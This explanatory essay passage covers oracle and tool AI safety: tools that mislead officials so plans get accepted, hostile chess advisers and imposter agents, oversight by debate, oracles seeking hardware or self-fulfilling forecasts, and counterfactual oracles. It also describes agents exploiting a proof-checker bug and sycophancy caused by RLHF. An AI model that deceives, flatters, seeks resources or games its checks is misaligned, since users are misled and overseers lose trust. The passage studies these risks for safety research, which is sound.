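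One problem is the loop, because no planner can check every action. If a plan has twenty steps with a hundred options at each, there are 10⁴⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3 × 10²³ years. Practical planners take shortcuts. A route-finder might use weighted A\* search, which explores promising roads first and guarantees only that its route is within a known factor of the best one. Yudkowsky's other example is the Rubik's Cube. A program can calculate exactly where any sequence of turns leads, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20.

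For open-ended problems, the recommended plan depends on the scoring rule and on which plans the search finds, so two tools with the same data and scoring rule could recommend different plans. This makes a tool less predictable, but it doesn't give the tool a motive. A route-finder that checks only some roads has no more stake in the driver's decision than one that checks every road.

The `report` function is a more serious problem. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. Somebody has to define what counts as a good explanation, and Yudkowsky argues that the obvious definitions go wrong in different ways. He borrows a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease.

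If the tool scores its answers by how accurate the patient's beliefs will be, it might reply that the patient will soon die and nothing can prevent it. The patient might then despair and commit suicide, which would make the forecast correct and end the disease at no cost. If the tool scores answers by their outcomes, it can tell the patient something false, as long as the patient's response leads to an outcome the scoring rule counts as good. If it scores them by the patient's happiness, persuading the patient to take mood-altering drugs may score higher than providing a cure.

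In all three cases, the score depends on how the user reacts to the answer. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) argues that a superintelligent tool would have this problem on a much larger scale. Even a plan that would kill everyone would list only steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a long series of commands, so readers would have to rely on the tool's summary to learn the plan's purpose. If a good summary is defined as one that people in the future will agree was good, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree would score very well. People can't choose a better definition by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what the plans behind them would do. Armstrong concludes that writing good summaries is nearly the entire problem.

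How strong this objection is depends on something that Karnofsky's outline leaves vague, namely what `prediction_function` assumes people will do with the plan. Commenters on both Karnofsky's critique and Armstrong's essay noticed the ambiguity. There are at least three possibilities:

| What the forecast assumes | Which plans score well |
|---|---|
| People carry out the whole plan | Plans that would work if people followed them |
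| People start the plan but may stop | Plans that people will not interrupt, including those whose harms appear too late |
| People see the plan and react to it | Plans that people will accept, even if the description misleads them |

Suppose plan A would save 100 lives but officials have only a 30% chance of accepting it, while plan B would save 60 and has a 90% chance. A tool that scores plans as if they will be fully carried out ranks A first. A tool that scores them by the predicted effect of showing them to officials ranks B first, because B would save 54 lives on average and A only 30. Now suppose a misleading description of A would raise its chance of acceptance to 95%. Showing A with that description would save 95 lives on average, so the second tool would choose it. The tool would mislead the officials even though nobody programmed it to deceive and it has no goal that lasts beyond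 the question.

Armstrong's claim that a tool would be driven to trick people is therefore right about a tool that takes people's reactions into account. The claim is much weaker for a tool that assumes people will carry out the whole plan. That is the more natural way to read Karnofsky's pseudocode. A programmer who writes `prediction_function` by hand can build in that assumption, but if a neural network learns to make the forecasts, it may be hard to tell which assumption it uses.

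Even a tool that predicts interruptions has a safety advantage over an agent. Armstrong imagines a plan to kill one named person after another. An agent could start carrying it out itself, but people following a tool's instructions would stop after a victim or two, so the plan would achieve little and the tool would not recommend it. However, scoring plans by what they would achieve despite interruptions also favors plans that look harmless until it is too late to stop.

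### Dangerous plans without a dangerous planner

A plan can do great harm even if the system that produced it has no goals. Suppose the tool in the road-safety example recommends closing a main road because nobody told it to consider ambulances. The plan is bad, but it does not involve a conflict in the sense of the five premises, because the tool does not compete with the town or resist correction. The council can add ambulance times to its request and ask again.

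If the planner had a goal of its own, such as getting access to more computers, it might deliberately include a harmful step that the council was likely to miss. Checking works much better against accidental flaws than against flaws chosen to escape notice. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of accidental flaws, and their misses are independent. Together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if a hostile planner picks flaws that people with the reviewers' training can't see, the second reviewer may add almost nothing.

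Armstrong points out a danger between these cases. The most effective plan for almost any purpose will use the most capable system available, which is the tool itself. Its plans will therefore tend to involve consulting it again or removing its restrictions. Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals applies here in a modified form, since money, computing power and freedom from interference help a plan succeed whether or not the planner cares about the result. People might acquire these things to carry out the plan, without any agent having sought them. They can still reject a step that would remove the tool's restrictions, provided they recognise what it would do.

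Yudkowsky admitted that he had not worked out precisely what people gain by having to approve a system's suggestions. As a rough illustration, suppose that 5 of a tool's 100 top-ranked plans hide a serious side effect. An agent that carried out all 100 would cause all five side effects. If people reviewed the plans first and caught 80% of the bad ones, they would carry out only one of the five.

Even a capable planner could show people plans with a flaw rate of 5%, because ranking can concentrate the flaws. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 candidate plans are flawed, and each flawed plan saves money by neglecting something the scoring rule leaves out. If the savings lift five of them into the top 100, and people see only those 100, the flaw rate rises from 1% among all the candidates to 5% among those shown.

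Review helps less as plans become harder to understand. Suppose five of every 100 plans are bad. If reviewers catch 40% of the bad ones, three get through. If they catch 10%, an average of 4.5 get through, and the tool is hardly safer than the agent. Even reviewers who catch 80% will let ten bad plans through if people use the tool for 1,000 plans instead of 100. One serious mistake may be tolerable if it means tearing down an expensive bridge, but not if it releases a deadly virus.

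Some plans are almost impossible to check by reading them. Yudkowsky imagines an oracle recommending a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer. People could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as the oracle predicts. Other answers are easy to check. In his Rubik's Cube example, anyone can check a 20-move solution by making the moves, however hard it was to find. Scientists could also test the protein on cells, then on animals and then on a few volunteers. Gradual testing works well when harms appear early and on a small scale, but badly when people can try a plan only once or when its harms appear only after everyone has adopted it.

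### Testing advice from good and hostile advisers

The hardest case is advice from a much more capable system that may be hostile. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes studying this case with chess, since chess programs are already far better than people. A player with an AI adviser would face an opponent without one. The adviser would be either friendly and try to help the player win, or hostile and try to make the player lose. The player would know the odds of each but not which adviser they had, and the odds would be bad enough that always following the advice was worse than always ignoring it. The player could choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed, which would show whether the advice mattered.

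A hostile adviser can't recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good until several moves later. A friendly adviser also has trouble winning the player's trust, because the best move may look bizarre to a human and a hostile adviser can make the same reassuring arguments.

Miller and colleagues use a simpler game to show when a player can work out which adviser they have. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors and gets a recommendation before each. A friendly adviser recommends the door with the great prize first. A hostile one won't, because the great prize is worth more than anything it could later make the player miss. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second recommendation.

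Suppose another door hides a trap that works only if the player opens it second. The great prize is worth 10 points, and the trap loses the player 50. A hostile adviser will now reveal the great prize, because the player's trust is worth more to it than the 10 points. Good advice in the first round therefore no longer shows that the adviser is friendly. This makes it much harder to learn from experience whether an oracle is safe. A hundred good plans are weak evidence about the next one if its failure could do more harm than all the others did good.

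Ignoring the adviser altogether can mean losing valuable help. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) measured how much a weak chess program gains when a strong one chooses a few of its moves. One well-timed move raised the weak program's average score from 0.51 to between 0.66 and 0.71, depending on the method for choosing the moment, and two raised it to 0.82. A hostile adviser might also need the player to trust it only once or twice, although the experiment tested only helpful moves.

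In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) reported a small trial with human advisers. In the first game, a fairly weak player faced a computer opponent with help from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. The player won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. The deceivers had mostly suggested good moves to build trust, and one of them argued the player out of a mistake that the honest adviser had recommended. Later the player rejected a good sacrifice that the honest adviser suggested, because it looked suspicious.

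In the second game, a beginner with much stronger advisers lost after making a capture that the honest adviser had called a horrible blunder. The beginner was also short of time, confused about chess notation and unaware that two advisers were lying. Zane organised only these two games, so they are little more than anecdotes.

In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) ran a larger experiment with AI agents. Four agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed four possible chess moves and voted on which to play. In some games, one agent was an imposter that argued for bad moves. Le Mercier and colleagues ran 20 games per condition and measured the median final position in hundredths of a pawn, where a positive number means the agents' side was ahead.

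| Who chose the moves | Median final position |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0 |
| Four honest agents | +198 |
| Three honest agents and a weak but honest player | +91 |
| Three honest agents and an imposter with highly developed strategies | −284.5 |
| The same group, after a warning that there might be an imposter | +145 |
| Four honest agents, after the same warning | +46.5 |

The imposter did much more damage than the weak player, which supports the distinction between bad plans and hostile planners. A warning largely solved the problem when there was an imposter, but it eliminated most of the group's advantage when there was none. The honest agents began accusing one another, and some even accused themselves.

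A separate detector that read the discussion and silently expelled suspects did better still, with a median of +262 against the same strategies. In those games one agent was the imposter throughout, while in the others the role could pass to a different agent each turn. The imposter was also no more capable than the agents it was deceiving, so the experiment shows little about how people would cope with a superhuman adviser.

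Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They tested people on claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. The adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, had to argue for a true statement in some sessions and a false one in others. A single adviser did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51% to 49%. When two copies of the model argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among groups that took a weighted vote, it rose from 46% to 65%.

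Debate did not reliably help weaker AI models acting as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which judges also did worse with one adviser than with a debate, often because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) modelled weaker systems overseeing stronger ones in four games. Debate had the highest estimated success rate, but oversight became less successful in all four games as the gap between the systems grew.

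These results make the 80% catch rate in the illustrative calculation look optimistic if the adviser is actively misleading. More than 40% of individual human judgments were wrong even after a debate. But Carro and colleagues tested factual claims, and readers have other ways to check whether a plan is good.

### Questioning, comparing and dropping a plan

Karnofsky's best reply is that people can question the tool about a plan as well as read it. In his pseudocode, the forecast is separate from the score. The scoring rule for road safety may ignore ambulances, but if the forecast covers them, the council can ask how long they will take to reach the hospital. The tool will report the delay because it has no stake in whether the council accepts the plan. With a more dangerous plan, such as an innocent-looking list of emails and laboratory grants, the recipient can ask how many people will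 be alive in ten years if everybody follows it.

People can also compare plans. They can ask for the ten best and find out why they differ, or ask for the one that changes the least. They can give the same request to a tool that another team built from different data. If the two tools give different ambulance times, the council knows where to investigate, even if it could not have found the error on its own.

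The simplest protection is that people can drop the plan. A tool's plan does nothing until someone carries it out, so a council that is unsure can wait a year or ask for something easier to check. An agent given the same task may already have closed the road. This protection would remain even if Yudkowsky were right that nobody can define a perfect explanation, because people can refuse any plan they don't understand. But they would then have to give up some excellent plans, perhaps including the cancer cure.

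Questioning and comparing are much less useful if the answers are dishonest. Karnofsky limited his argument to AI in which programmers can separate the calculation from what the program does with the result. That was a reasonable description of most software in 2012. In a modern language model, the same network writes the plan, the forecast and the explanation, and the explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the plan. If the model has learned to favour plans that people accept, its answer about the ambulances may be as misleading as the plan. The council would then need other evidence, which it could get, for example, by closing the road for a weekend and timing the ambulances.

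## What a reward for accuracy encourages

If an answering system has a goal, being right seems about as harmless as a goal can be. Grace imagines a machine that picks its output for accuracy and not for its effect, which suggests that such a goal need not be about the world at all.

Whether a reward for accuracy creates worrying incentives depends on what "being right" means. An *accuracy seeker* chooses its answers to earn the best possible accuracy score over the coming years. A *fitted predictor* is what developers get when they adjust a network until its outputs match a large body of old records. Both may give excellent answers. The accuracy seeker has the worrying incentives because its answers can affect its future scores, whereas no answer can change last year's weather records or how well a fitted predictor matched them. A fitted predictor can still do some of the same harm by accident.

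### Ways to improve a score

A common measure of accuracy is the *squared error*. The forecaster states a probability between 0 and 1, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the error is the square of the difference. A forecast of 0.7 has an error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event has probability *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected error is

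*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is at most 0.25, the value for a coin toss. The second is the forecaster's mistake. A system can therefore improve its score by making smaller mistakes or by forecasting events that are less uncertain.

More computing power should make mistakes smaller. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, lists computing hardware among an AI agent's likely instrumental goals, as Omohundro did for the chess robot.

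An accuracy seeker might even give a false answer to get the hardware. Suppose a government asks it whether a proposed data centre, which would run the system, is likely to pay for itself. The true chance is 50%. Saying 70% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected error on that question. But if the new hardware would cut the error by 0.001 on each of the next 1,000 questions, it would reduce the total error by 1. Even if the false answer makes the data centre only 5 percentage points more likely to be built, it reduces the expected error on later questions by 0.05, which is more than the 0.04 it adds.

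The example requires a system that values its scores on later questions, gets a question whose answer affects its hardware, and knows about that effect. A predictor fitted to old records doesn't meet the first requirement, because processors that arrive next year can't improve its match to those records.

A system could also lower its average error by drawing users towards easy questions. Suppose half of the questions are like coin tosses, with an expected error of 0.25, and the other half are about events that are 95% certain, with an expected error of 0.0475. The average is about 0.149. If users shift to asking easy questions nine times in ten, the average falls to about 0.068, although the system's predictions are no better. The system could encourage this shift by answering easy questions briefly and hard ones at such length that people stop asking them. Genewein and colleagues think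 an oracle that only minimizes its future prediction error would have an implicit incentive to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

Designers could weaken this incentive by comparing the system with a reference forecaster on the same question, so that it earns nothing for an answer that anyone could have given. How they add up the score also matters, because a system penalised for the sum of its errors does best when nobody asks it anything, while one that earns points for each good answer benefits from more questions and so has a reason to stay switched on.

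The most serious worry is that a system might make the world easier to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that this could be a good strategy for maximizing long-term accuracy, and Genewein and colleagues describe a similar incentive to exert control over the future. A system that forecasts a town's electricity use, for example, would make fewer errors if everyone in the town kept the same hours. People are hard to predict largely because they can change their minds, so a system that was good enough at influencing them could improve its score by leaving them fewer choices. That would put it in conflict with people even though its goal was only to predict accurately.

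A system that valued truth itself might have the opposite incentive. Genewein and colleagues discuss a "knowledge seeking" goal, under which a system chooses whatever it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Such a system would stop investigating anything it already understood, tend to avoid irreversible changes, and have little reason to simplify a world it was trying to learn about. But it would also have reason to run experiments, so it would be poorly suited to only answering questions.

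Most of these incentives disappear if the system values only the score for its current answer, because better hardware, easier questions and most ways of making people more predictable improve later scores. Genewein and colleagues say that such "myopic" systems could in principle avoid seeking resources or self-preservation, at least to some degree. One incentive remains, because a single forecast can make its own subject easier to predict.

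### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Machine learning researchers call this effect *performative prediction*, after the 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. A performative prediction influences the outcome it is about. The paper's simplest example is a bank that thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. According to *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), a forecast about the spread of a disease may prompt such drastic public health measures that the forecast later looks wrong.

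This undermines the usual method for getting honest forecasts. A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a score, and it is *proper* if forecasters can't expect a better score than they would get by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper as long as the forecast has no effect on the event. The forecaster then can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and minimizes (*p* − *q*)² by setting *p* equal to *q*. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the assumption of no influence to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who stated it explicitly, and notes that most work on scoring rules still relies on it. If readers react to the forecast in ways that affect the event, *q* depends on *p*, and the forecaster can also reduce *q*(1 − *q*).

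Bank runs show why this matters. Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a certain bank is to fail this month, and plans to print the answer. Exactly two forecasts would come true:

- If the newspaper prints 10%, most depositors leave their money where it is, and the bank fails with probability 10%. The expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- If it prints 98%, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 98%. The expected squared error is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196.

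Both forecasts are honest in the sense that each would be correct if published. But the second has less than a quarter of the first's error, so a system that maximizes its measured accuracy predicts the collapse. It can do this without planning beyond this one answer or intending to harm the bank.

The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, leads to the same choice. It penalises the forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The average penalty is about 0.33 for the 10% forecast and 0.10 for the 98% forecast.

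The system's choice in this example depends on the numbers, however. If the reassuring forecast were 1% instead of 10%, its expected squared error would be 0.0099, and the same system would reassure everyone. An accuracy goal rewards a system for producing whichever outcome it can make more certain, whether or not that outcome is better for people.

### When the best-scoring forecast is false

In the bank example, the newspaper at least prints the truth. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a forecaster seeking accuracy often wouldn't give it an honest forecast. They count a forecast as honest if it is a *fixed point*, or self-consistent, meaning that it equals the probability of the event once the forecast is out.

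They have their own bank-run example, in which a formula gives the chance of a run for every possible forecast. If the forecast is *p*, the chance is *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, because one of the brackets is then zero. Putting these three and a forecast of 100% into the formula gives the following errors:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Uncertainty term | Mistake term | Expected squared error |
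|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.054 |

Forecasting that a run is certain scores best, although the true chance of a run after that forecast is 94.6%. The score loses a little because the forecast is exaggerated, but gains more because the outcome is less uncertain. The table also illustrates their general result that, among several self-consistent forecasts, a strictly proper scoring rule always gives the best score to the highest or the lowest.

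A system that seeks accuracy can favor a dishonest forecast even when only one honest forecast exists. In a small example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads 60% of the time if the published forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by a fifth of a point. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 62.5%, with an expected error of 0.2344. A forecast of 66.7% raises the true chance to just 63.3%, so it is wrong by more than three points, yet its expected error is slightly lower, at 0.2333.

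Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this one, where the forecast has only a weak influence but the only honest answer doesn't score best. They also show that this mismatch is typical. If readers' reactions vary smoothly with the forecast and are drawn from a reasonably spread-out range of possibilities, then with probability 1 no forecast short of complete certainty is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

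For two outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most the strength of the forecast's influence times its distance from 50%. In the coin example, the gap equals this limit, 0.2 × 16.7 = 3.3 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and random reactions to the forecast. Over 948 such cases, the average error of the best-scoring forecast was 0.10, roughly the error from putting one outcome seven points too high and another seven points too low. They present this as a toy setting, and its forecasts strongly influenced outcomes, so the errors would probably be smaller for most real questions.

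Designers can fix some of this. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a scoring rule for cases with only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly readers react to the forecast. The rule can make the best report as close to honest as designers like, but it also makes the stakes very uneven. A human forecaster might win millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and only a few cents when it is near one half, and the proof shows that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. Designers who knew that a bank run was the bad outcome could choose the version that favours the lowest, but they would then be relying on their own judgment of what is good as well as on accuracy.

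For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can rule out every error in the forecast, and the possible error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes/no outcomes, but the model also gives the user a way to audit.

### What happens with a fitted predictor

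These results all concern a forecaster that chooses its report by comparing the scores that different reports would produce. None of them shows that a fitted predictor would announce a bank run to improve its score. A fitted predictor's developers compared its outputs with outcomes that had already happened, so no version of it ever scored better by influencing anyone. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an AI trained purely on historical data may not learn to account for the effects of its own predictions.

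That "may not" is weaker than "cannot". A good enough model of the world would include the fact that newspapers can start bank runs. But knowing this is different from having a reason to exploit it, just as an economist can understand bank runs without wanting one.

The makers of most real predictors retrain them on new data, which the predictors have influenced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a cycle in which people optimise the model and its release then changes the data. With the coin, a first forecast of 50% leads to heads 60% of the time. The next forecast is therefore 60%, which leads to 62%, then 62.4%, and the series settles at 62.5%, the honest answer. It never reaches 66.7%, because each round of retraining takes the latest results as given and only fits the predictor to them.

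Perdomo and colleagues call the honest end point *performatively stable* and the best-scoring forecast *performatively optimal*. They prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the error measure is well behaved and outcomes don't react too strongly to the model. Without those conditions, retraining can fail to converge.

A stable prediction can still do harm. In the bank-run example with the formula, a predictor that starts at 50% drifts down to 10% over repeated retraining, while one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. The second predictor helps to ruin a bank, although it has no goal and each retraining was an attempt to match the facts. This is a serious accident but not a conflict, and the predictor would not resist if the newspaper stopped printing its forecasts. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which retraining leads to the stable point with the *worst*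 possible accuracy, so a predictor's developers can't even count on retraining to make it accurate.

People might not notice the influence either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A predictor with a perfect track record could therefore have foreseen events or helped to cause them.

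When forecasts are self-fulfilling, 10% and 90% might both be correct once published, so the facts don't determine which one the system should give. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the concern that even a purely predictive AI would in effect be free to choose among such prophecies. When a predictor is retrained, its starting point determines which forecast it settles on. But if training had left the system with a slight preference about banks, that preference could determine the forecast instead without making it less accurate, and checking its forecasts against events would reveal nothing wrong.

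Selection can also make the distinction between the two kinds of system less clear. Suppose a company sells two fitted predictors in different countries and after a year keeps the one with the better live record. In the example with forecasts of 10% and 98%, the company would keep the predictor that announced collapses, because it would have the lower error. Neither predictor was pursuing a score, but choosing on live accuracy would still reward influence, and many rounds of this would favour whatever kind of system is good at influencing outcomes.

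### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the *counterfactual oracle* to remove an accuracy seeker's reason to influence its readers. Unlike their low-bandwidth oracle, it can write as much as it likes. It works as follows:

1. People ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces its answer, which nobody sees yet.
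3. A random event, called an *erasure*, happens with some small probability, say one time in a hundred.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until the outcome is known, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.
5. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

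The oracle has to choose its answer before it knows whether there will be an erasure. It is rewarded only if there is one, so it gives the answer that would score best in that case. After an erasure, no reader can react to the answer, so the answer can't affect the outcome. The scoring rule is then proper again, and the oracle scores best by answering honestly. The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is the scoring rule. The best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure.

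Suppose the bank would fail with probability 12% if the newspaper printed no forecast. An oracle that answers 12% has an expected squared error of 0.12 × 0.88 ≈ 0.11 when its answer is erased. If it answers 98% instead, nobody reads the answer, so the chance of failure stays at 12% and the expected error rises to about 0.85. The self-fulfilling forecast is therefore no longer the best choice. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that such a system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't increase that reward by using the answer to influence the world.

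The oracle also gains nothing by persuading people to release it, because they would do so only after reading its answer, and it gets no reward for answers that people read. But the reward has to be episodic, as in the low-bandwidth design, meaning that it depends only on the current question. Otherwise the oracle could use an answer that people read today to recommend buying it more processors, which would increase its reward on later questions.

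The main drawback is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody sees its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When a forecast was published, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the oracle learned to forecast 6, and publication raised the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased but stayed well above zero when they were published. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true after publication, but the oracle was not rewarded for finding it.

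This experiment illustrates the design's drawback more than its safety. The network had a single hidden layer and learned only from erased episodes, so it was a fitted predictor that could not have manipulated anyone under any reward.

For some questions, such as tomorrow's weather, the counterfactual answer is just as useful, because reading the forecast doesn't change the outcome. For others, people may prefer the counterfactual answer. A health ministry deciding whether to act on an epidemic needs to know how many people will fall ill if it hears no warning and takes no special action. That answer is much less useful for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare once the warning is out. The design removes the oracle's incentive to influence people, but its answers can still influence them. If the honest counterfactual forecast for a shaky bank were 70%, publishing it could still start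 a run.

The oracle also needs outcomes to learn from, which limits what people can ask. The question "Will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and reports the result. With one erasure in every hundred questions, people have to ask a hundred questions for each scored example and go without the answer to that one. Making erasures more frequent would speed up learning but waste more answers.

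The design's safety then depends on the automated scorer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate it, which is a strong assumption about a superintelligence whose answers, in the case that matters, are read only by the scorer. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study of AI agents trying to prove hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Those agents had far more freedom than an oracle does. Still, a scorer that only compares a number with a share price has much less to exploit than one that must read pages of text, so the safest version of the design can give only the simplest answers.

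A second oracle can undo this arrangement. Suppose the first oracle's answer is erased and the newspaper asks another oracle the same question. If the first oracle foresees this, its best answer is a forecast for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. When that answer is 98%, the first oracle should say 98% too. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the oracle plans as if people always saw a blank screen, and repeats the warning that people may respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle. A newspaper can make a rule against consulting a second oracle, but it can't stop a competitor from printing its own forecast.

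## How training could give an answering system goals

Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they can't directly choose what goals the finished network will have, if any, so they can't just decide to build a fitted predictor instead of an accuracy seeker. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces implicit agency, or goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified, to training on people's approval and training to imitate people's writing. Training might also produce a network that searches for ways to meet an objective of its own.

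The argument for conflict depends on the system having a preference that lasts from one conversation to the next, concerns something beyond the answer itself, and leads the system to choose answers for their expected effects. Almost any consistent tendency can look like a goal from outside without meeting these conditions. Suppose a chatbot praises every business plan because praise earned it good ratings in training. One user's plan is hopeless, and the user will be furious when the business fails next month. A chatbot with only a habit of praising would still praise the plan, whereas one with a lasting goal of being liked would warn the user now if it could foresee this anger.

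Developers usually train a chat system in stages. They first train a network to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which gives them a *base model*. They then fine-tune it on example conversations with a helpful assistant, and finally reward it for answers that people prefer.

### Answers that win approval

In the final stage, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Because the reward depends on how readers react, training can favour *sycophancy* if readers like hearing that they are right. Sycophancy means flattering people or agreeing with them when they are wrong.

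*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the process, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*) and then rescales the results to add up to 1, where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how hard the developers push for reward. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 30% of the time. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user, the trained model agrees 54% of the time when *β* is 1 and 76% when *β* is 2. If correcting the user earns the extra point instead, agreement falls to 14% when *β* is 1.

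The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With *β* at 1 and an extra point for agreeing, a model that agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing about 3% of the time. Training on approval therefore does the most damage on questions where the model was already undecided.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and, for each question, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models favoured correction on most questions, but gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of them. The researchers then had a chat model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions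 where the reward favoured it and less common on the others.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that flattery was common in finished products. They gave 11 chat models 11,587 prompts, including requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and descriptions of harmful acts. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

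Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering answers better, trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. So people may reward flattery even when it harms them.

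A chatbot could learn to flatter users without having a goal. Its reward during training depends on how somebody rates the answer, and what the user does next month doesn't affect it. This could easily produce a habit of flattery without giving the chatbot a goal concerning the user's later opinion. The habit could still do serious harm, since a person may leave a marriage or invest their savings because of one flattering answer.

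A lasting goal would be more likely if the reward depended on events after the conversation. For example, a company might reward a chatbot based on how many users return over the following month. Answers that made users dependent would score well, and a system that planned to make users dependent might do better than one that merely flattered them. Cheng and colleagues warn that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery because it increases use. But rewarding return visits might produce only habits that happen to bring people back. To establish that the chatbot had a goal, researchers would have to show that it changed its methods when flattery stopped working.

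### Drives learned from people's writing

Training on approval is only one source of flattery. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from five families, at different stages of training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured how often outside suggestions changed a correct answer. They found two behaviours with different origins that together look like a single tendency to flatter.

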